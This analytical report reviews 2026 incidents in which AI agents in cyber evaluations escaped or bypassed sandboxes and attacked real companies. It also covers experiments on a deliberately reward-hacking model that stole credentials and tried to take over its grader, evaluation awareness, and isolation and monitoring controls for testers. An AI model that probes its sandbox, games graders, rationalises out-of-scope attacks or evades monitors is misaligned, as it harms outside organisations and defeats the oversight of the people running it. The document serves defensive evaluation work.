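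Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models could arguably have mistaken real companies for simulated ones, because Anthropic had told them they had no internet access and hacking exercises often contain realistic details. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a failure of operational security and two problems with the models themselves.

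The September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions in July from what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. During the incident, the model's reasoning showed clear recognition of signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems, so the model could evidently recognise the signs when it was not carrying out an attack.

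Anthropic also restarted the run from points before the attack and changed what the model saw. When there were stronger signs that the systems were real, the model's output mentioned this possibility more often, but its actions did not change significantly. If a false belief that the systems were not real had fully explained the attack, weakening that belief should have made the model more cautious.

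Another of these experiments could support the July reading. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went on to upload the package by its original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is consistent with a model that held a false belief stubbornly and gave it up only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of recklessness than of deliberate dishonesty.

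The operational explanation is more persuasive for Opus 4.7. In its reasoning, the model identified the target as a real company but assumed it must be part of the exercise, because the name matched and the network led there. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The original prompt had set no limits on where to search for the flag, and a clear list of permitted targets might well have prevented the damage. Anthropic still considers the behaviour reckless because the model almost never questioned its assumption.

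The unreleased research model is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself. But when Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model continued the attack most of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of the targets are impossible.

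The task was impossible, which explains why the agents looked for another route but not why they attacked an outside company. Their instructions made clear that only the specified flaw counted. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. Mistaken beliefs therefore explain much less here than in Anthropic's cases. OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to training, in which agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing systems they were not meant to use.

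Outside experts had already disagreed in July about whether the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker that the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Both spoke the day after OpenAI's first disclosure, and the later evidence about the instructions favours Hobbhahn. The two agree that the agents had no malicious goal of their own, and the evidence supports this too, since the agents were still trying to pass the test.

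AISI acknowledges that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and it cannot be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. But agents also acted out of scope in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but the other models had the same conditions in 79 runs and took an out-of-scope action in only one.

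Meta and Irregular gave only an operational explanation. Irregular told Reuters that the Meta incident did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Even if that is true, the model could have behaved recklessly using simple techniques and an open connection, which Irregular's statement doesn't address.

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the same is probably true of Meta's. But a faulty network setting can't explain why the models behaved differently from one another once they were online. Gemini broke into real companies and then withdrew, while Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Differences in their tasks may explain some of this. In September, METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts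 and staff.

### What carries over to open-weight models

An open network path gives a model the same access to outside systems whether or not its weights are public. Irregular specialised in this kind of testing and Anthropic reviewed some of its transcripts, yet both believed the network was closed. A small team that trusts a benchmark's supplied settings has even less reason for confidence, as the Kimi K3 test showed. The team could check the network with very little effort by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run.

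Unsolvable tasks are also a risk in tests of open-weight models. They contributed to the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, and two of the models in Anthropic's tests targeted real companies after they could not reach their simulated targets. Anyone who runs ExploitGym on an open-weight model gets the same unsolvable tasks. A home-made test can also become unsolvable by accident, for instance if the practice server crashes while the agent is still looking for it. Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it.

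Most testers of open-weight models are also unlikely to have live monitoring, and these cases show that some monitoring isn't enough. OpenAI received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A record of the outside addresses the agent contacted would not have depended on that reasoning.

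These tests ran without misuse filters by special arrangement, but downloaded open-weight models normally run without them. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a task, could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. Testers of open-weight models can at least write a system prompt that sets limits.

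The capability shown in the Hugging Face attack may not carry over to tests of open-weight models. The model behind most of the attack was unreleased and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days and shared one package server. Few people who test open-weight models could afford to work at that scale, and a single agent on a rented machine has no other agents to exchange messages with.

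Anthropic's incidents required much less skill. Anthropic says the models in the first three relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. The earliest known case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, as AISI has estimated, the best of them may have reached a similar level between May and August. This calculation is rough because AISI compared the best models of each kind, and Opus 4.6 may not have been the strongest closed model in January.

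A similar incident with an open-weight model could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic found its cases because it had kept the transcripts, a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search them, and it had the resources to search again after missing one. A hobbyist who deletes the logs after scoring a run would have no way to find out later. The lack of reported harm from open-weight tests is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

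## What controlled experiments show about capability, willingness and containment

Little is recorded about incidents involving open-weight agents, so much of the evidence about how dangerous they are to test has to come from experiments. An agent harms outsiders only if it can and tries to. Researchers need to test ability and willingness separately, because a model can have one without the other. The best measurements of ability described below cover open-weight models, but nearly all the measurements of willingness cover closed ones.

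### How capable Kimi K3 was

ExploitBench gives an agent partial credit for each stage of an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine. An early stage is reproducing a crash, and the last is taking control of the target by running code of the attacker's choice. UK AISI and CAISI report that two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scored 32% and 24%. K3 did not reach the last stage in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it in 20 on average.

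K3 failed 41 times, but by the rule of three, its true success rate on tasks of this kind could still be as high as about 7%. The institutes also place models on a single scale of cyber ability, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. K3's position on that scale is less certain because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

In "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its other nine averaged about step 15. Four released closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so the average step is a better basis for comparing models than the number of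 completions.

The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. An agent that left a test environment would have to gain that access itself, but the closed models in Anthropic's incidents did so with basic techniques. K3's failure at the last milestone is therefore more reassuring when the sandbox is well maintained than when the agent has an open network path. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench and reports that advanced models often escaped from containers that had common configuration mistakes, while smaller models did much worse and no model solved the hardest tasks.

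K3's scores date from July 2026, and newer open-weight and closed models have come out since. If the lag is four to seven months, as AISI has estimated, some open-weight model will match July's closed models between November 2026 and February 2027, but closed models will have improved further by then. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. That benchmark measures finding flaws, not exploiting them, so its figures can't be compared with K3's.

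### A model trained on tasks it could cheat

Anthropic ran an unusually direct experiment on willingness in August 2026, using closed models. It trained a model of the same class as its Opus line with reinforcement learning on 80 of its own training environments, each a task with a scoring method that rewards the model for success. Anthropic chose environments that models had exploited in real training runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. It wanted to see what its training might produce without the usual effort to remove such environments.

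Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, describe how the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, behaved in three simulations based on real incidents:

- In a version of AISI's July test, the prompt told the model that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the test was in scope. It attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real.
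- In a version of the Hugging Face breach, it attacked the package server, stole credentials, tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader.
- In a third simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared real and then attacked it.

Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack. Anthropic also tested several of its publicly available models and reports that none misbehaved to the same degree.

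The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training changed the model. It can't show by itself that learning to cheat was the cause, because a lot of extra reinforcement learning on any tasks might make a model more persistent. The public models help answer this objection, since Anthropic had also trained them with reinforcement learning, but in environments it had tried to clean up. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary training, because every environment used for Hacker-Opus was exploitable. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in the spring, it flagged just over a tenth of them, and some of those had other faults.

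The biggest limitation is that no computer executed Hacker-Opus's commands. Another language model simulated every tool call and made up the output. An attack could succeed in the simulation but fail against real software, so the experiment shows what the agent was willing to try, but not whether it would have worked. A simulating model may also contradict itself or invent implausible details, and an agent that notices may stop treating the situation as real.

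Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found it very hard to detect the problem with ordinary behavioural tests. Agentic evaluations always score the agent, so a model that seems harmless in conversation could still attack outside systems to raise its score. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for the underlying tendency of a model to form an idea of its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI notes that versions of several frontier models saved during training reasoned about their graders without special prompting.

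Other research supports part of Anthropic's explanation, that flawed training teaches models to cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained on four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, which appears to describe the same experiments, gives an example in which models changed the field that held their score instead of solving the task. These results are much weaker evidence that cheating then spreads to attacks on other people's computers.

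### How other Claude models behaved

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives rates for eight of its production models in three simulated scenarios. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution was outside the permitted scope, and Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. In the sandbox scenario, the model had ordinary technical work that it could not finish without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. The Hugging Face scenario had no honest route to the flag, and Anthropic made the exploits simple so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill.

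| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Hacker-Opus (Opus 4.8 variant) | no figure | no figure | 38% |

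How the models rank on willingness depends heavily on the scenario, so a single figure for each model would hide the variation. Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs.

These rates are probably too high to apply to ordinary testing, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an AISI test in which Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 21% of runs on the live internet. That was far below its simulated rate of 82%, even though AISI also counted less serious actions.

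In another test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and measured how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Pogorelec. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) calls these incidents escapes, though some may not be escapes in the strict sense, given the weakened sandbox.

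Two of Anthropic's other experiments suggest that instructions can change a model's willingness considerably. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company's system about 69% of the time. A banner on that system stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A firmer note addressed to the model cut the rate to zero. In the other experiment, Anthropic told the unreleased research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target down.

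Testers of open-weight models can easily add the same sentences to their prompts. But the effect may not be as large, because both experiments used Claude models, and Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems despite a clear statement that those systems were out of scope.

### What is known about open-weight agents' willingness

There is much less evidence on whether open-weight agents would try. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on 14 models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic was looking for serious misbehaviour, so the simulations can show that a behaviour exists but not how often it would occur in ordinary tests.

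The known cases of cheating by open-weight models don't provide a rate that can be compared with the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. IQuest-Coder-V1's rate isn't comparable because the model copied its answers from files inside its own container, and Frontier Security's test of K3 provides no rate.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes cheating as common among current agents. Agents write the expected answers directly into their code or tamper with the tests, and they sometimes ignore instructions not to, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning. The overview cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. People who run an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning, so they have a good chance of catching such cases. They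 would have to detect the other 28% from the agent's actions.

Further training could also make any such measurement outdated, and Hacker-Opus suggests that someone could unintentionally make a model more dangerous. A hobbyist might try to improve an open-weight coding agent by rewarding it for passing benchmark tasks. The BenchJack audit found working exploits for all ten benchmarks it examined, so the agent might well learn to cheat, and the hobbyist would see only a rising score. A short training run on a small model may have much less effect than Anthropic's large run, but people who download the resulting model would have no easy way to tell.

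### What stronger isolation costs

Testers who can't count on a model's restraint need to know how much a stronger boundary would slow them down. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and the software that supervises it in separate virtual machines, which the processor keeps apart. An agent that takes over its own virtual machine still can't change the network rules or the logs. On 12 agent tasks, average completion time rose by 7% and the time spent on local work by 33%, while the rate of data transfer between the agent and its supervisor fell by 51–70%.

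The overall slowdown was small largely because the agent spent most of its time waiting for replies from GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. It would be more noticeable with a fast local model. Abdollahi and colleagues measured a prototype on a development board, and expect the overhead to be lower on the processors the design is meant for. Airlock enforces only the rules the user gives it. Under Frontier's allowlist, it would have let K3 download the solution from GitHub.

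Misuse filters would be easier to add, but they would block the hacking that the test is meant to measure. The filters that would have blocked Anthropic's three main incidents triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. They would therefore have stopped the tests almost as soon as they began.

### When models mistake tests and real systems for each other

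Every time a Claude model did something severely harmful in Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulations, it had stated that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of the harmful runs with Mythos 5, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Since the models were right that they were in a simulation, these runs can't show whether they would attack a system they believed was real.

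A model that attacks only systems it believes are simulated would still be dangerous if its beliefs were unreliable, and the real incidents suggest that they are. The unreleased research model concluded that it was connected to a complete copy of the internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of Anthropic's replays of that part of the run. As with Mythos 5, a fresh copy of the model judged the same evidence better. It interpreted 66% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, compared with 31% during the incident.

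In replays of the moment when the research model had originally stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the internet was real, and never when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. The model's conclusions about its surroundings evidently affected its actions strongly, so a test that the model recognises as a test could produce more harmful behaviour than a real system would.

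Suspicion of being tested can also have the opposite effect and make a model behave better. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's use of tools that examine a model's internal state during audits. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of the Opus 5.5 transcripts, these tools linked an internal sense of being in a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

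The objection also applies to the sandbox results. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better training, models getting better at detecting tests, or both. The 43% comes from audits that were separate from the sandbox test, so it can't be used to correct the 3.1%. Anthropic and AISI have disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

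Researchers could settle the matter only by watching how agents treat real systems whose owners have not consented, and no responsible evaluator would arrange that. They can still learn from accidental cases. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's simulations, but Anthropic has disclosed that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. One case is compatible with a very low rate of such behavior, but not with the rate of zero observed in the simulations.

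## What published rules for evaluators require, and which failures they would have stopped

Testers can't know in advance how far an agent will go, so they depend on the controls they put in place before a run. Several organisations have published such controls, many in response to the incidents of summer 2026, and they largely agree on what a careful tester should do. But nearly all wrote for partners, staff or benchmark designers, and none can compel a person who has downloaded a model's weights to follow them. All the incidents discussed below except the Kimi K3 case involved closed models.

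### Who wrote the rules, and whom they bind

Anthropic has published the most detailed rules for running a test. On August 31, 2026, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber tests with its own harness, sandbox or agents, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally. They do not apply to customers who use a model with its safeguards on.

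Anthropic can insist on these practices because it decides who gets its models, a power nobody has over published weights. It paused outside cyber tests after the incidents and resumed them only with the practices in place. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the commitment as a requirement, so a partner that refused would presumably lose access. ITPro also reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

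AISI's sandboxing protocol of August 2025 sets no minimum level of isolation and leaves the choice to the people responsible for each test. Since its July incident, AISI has required staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also building finer network controls into its simulated networks, adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. These changes bind only AISI, and other users of Inspect get the software and the advice but can ignore the advice.

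The Agent-Eval Checklist, which Wang and colleagues published with the BenchJack audit, has 30 yes-or-no items for benchmark designers. Six separate the agent from the grader and the answers, and five limit what the agent can do in its sandbox. For example, designers should not give the agent root access by default or expose the Docker socket to it. They should limit outbound traffic to the hosts a task needs, switch it off for tasks that need none, and review permissions task by task. The other 19 items protect the score in other ways, such as checking that an agent that submits nothing scores zero. The checklist has no items on live monitoring. It also has none on the wording of the agent's instructions or whether a task is solvable, which are gaps because a designer could address both.

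METR has built its rules into Hawk, its platform for running evaluations. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* says that a Hawk sandbox starts with no internet access, and that cyber tests must keep it that way unless their agreed scope includes outside systems. Hawk has two isolation levels. At "standard", the task's own files can allow network access. At "strict", only the settings for the whole evaluation can do so, and Hawk refuses to run a task that asks for internet access those settings don't grant, which is harder to overlook than a written rule. But METR warns that several of these guarantees don't apply when someone runs the same task with Docker on their own machine, as a small team probably would.

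American government guidance has concentrated on cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI blog post by Hamin and Edelman, advises evaluators to review transcripts, close loopholes in tasks, put clear rules in the prompt and agree for each benchmark which tools and resources an agent may use. CAISI also built a tool to search its own past transcripts for cheating. This advice would help a tester in the position of Frontier Security, whose main loss was a meaningless score, but it aims to make results comparable, not to protect outsiders.

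Other organisations have promised rules. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it handles outside testing, including requests for internet access, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announced a white paper on safe cyber evaluations, and OpenAI said it would take part. These announcements cover the right subjects but contain no specific requirements that a tester could check a sandbox against.

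### How each control works

Under Anthropic's practices, a cyber test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and the only outside connection is to the model's interface. If a test needs more access, Anthropic and the partner must first decide whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that went out of scope. If researchers serve an open-weight model themselves and call it from outside the sandbox, the sandbox needs no outside connection.

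Hawk offers a setting between a closed network and an open one, in which requests to named websites go through a proxy that accepts only the kinds used for reading. On GitHub, for example, an agent can copy a project but cannot upload changes to it. METR notes that the proxy does not stop an agent from sending out information hidden in a web address, and that some sites carry out actions even in response to a read request.

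To keep credentials outside the sandbox, the harness holds the model's access key and calls the model. Hawk rejects an evaluation whose settings include such a key. If the agent needs a private outside service, Hawk's proxy can add the password after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent never sees the password, but it can still use the account for whatever the proxy's rules permit.

Anthropic requires testers to confirm that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation. In a more demanding check, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the network stays off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic wants partners to do this at length, because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs and a short trial could miss a rare escape. METR acknowledges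 that Hawk does not yet do this automatically, and tells users to read the final network settings themselves before a sensitive run.

Irregular now recommends checking before each run that the names of fictional companies do not belong to real ones, because new domains appear constantly. It normally does this check when it builds a scenario, but it missed a little-known domain in the one where models attacked a real company.

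Confirming that a task is solvable removes one reason for an agent to look elsewhere. The most direct method is to run a known solution in the same sandbox, with the same network settings. This check has to happen shortly before the run, since a target server may go down in between.

Anthropic also asks partners to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies but the description is false, and a model that believes the description may conclude that the real websites it finds are part of the simulation. Anthropic saw this happen with Mythos 5, which took genuine security certificates and the date 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were simulated.

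Live monitoring compares the model's reasoning, commands and network traffic with the scope of the exercise. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks out-of-scope actions before the harness carries them out.

Monitoring is hard to do well in hacking tests because ordinary security tools raise an alarm at nearly everything the agent is supposed to do. Irregular found real breaches in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of clean runs would produce about 100 false alarms for each real breach. A closed network makes monitoring much easier, because any traffic to an outside address is a violation.

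### The controls against the incidents

The table gives a judgement of what each control would have done if the testers had applied it properly. "Limited" means fewer or shorter attacks, and "detected" means the testers would have learned of the problem but might not have stopped it.

| Control | Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Closed models at Irregular | AISI's July test |
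|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Prevented | Probably prevented, but only with the package server offline too | Prevented | Prevented |
| Keys outside the sandbox | No effect | No known effect | No effect | No known effect |
| Boundary check before the run | Prevented, if it covered GitHub | Possibly detected the flaw | Prevented | No effect |
| Task confirmed solvable | Unclear | Limited | Limited | Limited |
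| Scope written as an instruction | Possibly prevented | Little effect | Limited | Possibly limited |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Detected | Limited | Limited | Limited |

In the Kimi K3 case, a fully closed network would have kept the model from downloading the solution. A boundary check that tried only one ordinary address would not have revealed the problem, because the sandbox blocked most websites. Frontier needed to try each address on its allowlist, or to read the list and consider what an agent could find there. Hawk's read-only proxy would not have prevented the download, because it permits the kind of copying that K3 did.

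The repository was public, so K3 needed no keys. A firm note stopped Claude in Anthropic's replays, so a clear ban on looking up answers might have stopped K3, though K3 may respond differently. It is unknown whether K3 could have solved the challenge. According to Paganini, Frontier recommends blocking the network by default and auditing the agent's commands and traffic. An audit after the run would have detected the download too late to prevent it, but evaluators could still have discarded the score.

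OpenAI already barred its agents from direct internet access, but they got around the rule through the package server. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. *Agent Sandboxing*, from the software company OpenHands, recommends a stricter setup in which the agent has no outbound path, even through a proxy, and installs software from an internal copy of the packages it needs. This works only if the server holding the copy is also offline. If OpenAI's server had been offline, the agents would have needed another vulnerability to get out.

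A simple connection test would have missed the flaw in OpenAI's sandboxes, because they would have appeared closed, as intended. Having the models try to escape might have exposed it, but a short trial with a few agents could easily have failed even though very large numbers of agents succeeded. Removing the unsolvable tasks would have removed much of the agents' motive for the attack. A clearer statement of scope would probably have achieved little, because the agents had already identified the attack as out of scope.

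OpenAI's June alert left staff to decide whether to end the run. A monitor that ended it automatically would have limited the activity and might have led OpenAI to close the route before July. In its first disclosure, quoted by Willison, Hugging Face attributed the breach to an agent harness but could not identify the model. A victim can therefore stop an attack through monitoring without learning whose test caused it.

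A rule against internet access would not have prompted any change at Irregular, because everyone already believed the network was closed. A single successful request to an outside address would have shown that it was open. Anthropic lists validating network paths and real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

Anthropic also thinks that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Irregular's account makes this a little less certain. In the scenario with the real domain, the instructions gave the target's name and the internal addresses to search, and most runs stayed within them, but a few targeted the real domain. However, telling a model where the target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere, and Anthropic says its prompt set no such limit. A clear prohibition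 would probably have reduced the number of attacks.

The solvability check is also rated only "limited" at Irregular, because it would have applied to only some of the incidents. Two of the models turned to real companies after failing to reach their simulated targets, but in Anthropic's account, the model that published a malicious package had no such trouble. The effectiveness of monitoring would have depended on its design. A rule that ended any run with outside traffic would have caught the package incident early, whereas Anthropic's new monitors missed it.

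AISI had opened its network on purpose, so a boundary check would only have confirmed the setting. Its prompt contained part of a scope statement. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that agents were allowed to attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but did not cover how agents could use the internet. Some agents still acted against outsiders, so the table lists fuller instructions only as something that might have limited this. Confirming that the task was solvable would have corrected the prompts that made it look impossible, but agents also broke the rules in runs with correct prompts. Monitoring designed for the test could have allowed earlier intervention than the general security alert did.

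Keeping keys outside the sandbox would not have changed any of these cases. The closed models mostly used credentials they had stolen from their victims or obtained by opening accounts. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. The rule is still worth following, because AISI's experiment with OpenClaw showed how much an agent can learn from connections and settings inside its sandbox.

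### What two people with a rented machine could do

Suppose two people with no security staff and no developer to consult want to run an open-weight model on a public set of bug-fixing tasks. They rent one machine, serve the model on it and use Inspect. Going by the incidents, they should first close the network and prove that it is closed.

Evaluators can download the weights, tasks, software packages and container images while the machine is online, then disconnect the containers. In Inspect, disconnecting them takes one line in the configuration file. AISI documents an option that makes Inspect use only images already on the machine. If a task needs several containers, an internal network lets them communicate only with each other.

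If the rental company offers a firewall outside the machine, they should also set it to drop all outgoing traffic except their own login session. This adds a second barrier if the agent breaks out of its container. It also stops the inference server from fetching web addresses for the agent, the weakness that attackers found in Nguyen's kit.

The machine should hold no GitHub login, cloud password or other work. The pair serve the model themselves, so they have no provider's key to protect. But many cloud companies have an internal address where programs on a rented machine can request that machine's credentials. METR blocks Hawk's sandboxes from that address, and a container with no network cannot reach it.

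Before each run, a short script inside the container should try to reach the internet. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a guide from a software vendor, recommends trying both a website's name and a fixed IP address, and not treating one failed request as proof that the container is isolated. Its example request times out after five seconds, so trying an ordinary site, an IP address, GitHub and the Python package site would take at most 20 seconds. If any attempt succeeds, the script should stop the agent from starting.

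Next, the pair can run each task's reference solution in the closed sandbox and drop the tasks where it fails. This also exposes tasks that turn out to need the internet. The pair must remove the solutions before the agent starts. Anthropic gives no time or cost for the check. It should take mostly machine time for bug-fixing tasks with automatic tests, but a hacking task without a supplied solution might take an expert days.

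The prompt needs just a few extra sentences telling the agent to work only on the files in its folder, not to access the internet, and to stop and explain if it cannot finish. A similar permission to stop worked well in Anthropic's replays with an unreleased Claude model.

Anthropic accepts a monitor based on fixed rules, which is all that two people are likely to manage. They could cap each run's time and number of steps, and end a run when a command tries to contact an outside address. They should keep every transcript and read at least the highest-scoring ones. Hawk also lets a person approve each tool call, which is practical for a handful of runs but not for hundreds.

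A container is probably enough for this test if the pair install security updates. Inspect checks that Docker has the features it needs, but not that Docker is up to date. AISI warns users not to rely on an ordinary user account to contain an adversarial model, because a capable one may gain root access inside its container. For a hacking test, they should add a virtual machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* and the University of Cambridge guide both describe a ready-made product for this. According to the guide, the agent's login tokens stay outside the virtual machine. The rented machine must be able to run virtual machines, which not every rental allows. The closest available figure for the slowdown is 7%, which Abdollahi and colleagues measured on a prototype with a different design.

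Everything except that virtual machine would probably take the pair an afternoon, mostly spent on the reference solutions. They would leave out the demanding parts of Anthropic's practices, namely the long supervised escape attempts, the second sandbox and a monitor that can interpret the agent's reasoning. They would also have no outsider to check their work.

### The objection that isolation hides what a model can do

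Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read about the software they are attacking and rent servers. An agent without internet access can do none of this, so testers may underestimate how dangerous it is. AISI gave this as its reason for allowing open internet access in the July test, where it wanted agents to find their own tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because without it a scenario no longer resembles the threat it is meant to measure.

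Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that security specialists are debating whether to connect their test environments to the internet, although technology firms have kept such environments isolated for a generation. Willison found the lack of any network sandboxing the most surprising thing about AISI's test.

Testers can replace much of what an agent gets from the internet with safer substitutes, such as an offline copy of a package site, imitations of outside services and a read-only connection for documentation. But they have to guess what the agent will need, and AISI noted when it released its toolkit that this is hard to predict. Hawk's proxy logs at least some of the requests it refuses, so testers can see what the agent tried to fetch, add whatever is harmless and run the test again.

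No simulation fully replaces testing an agent's attacks on real people and companies. A simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one, and a test with simulated people will miss some of an agent's ability. Evaluators have to accept that limitation because the people an agent would attack have not agreed to take part.

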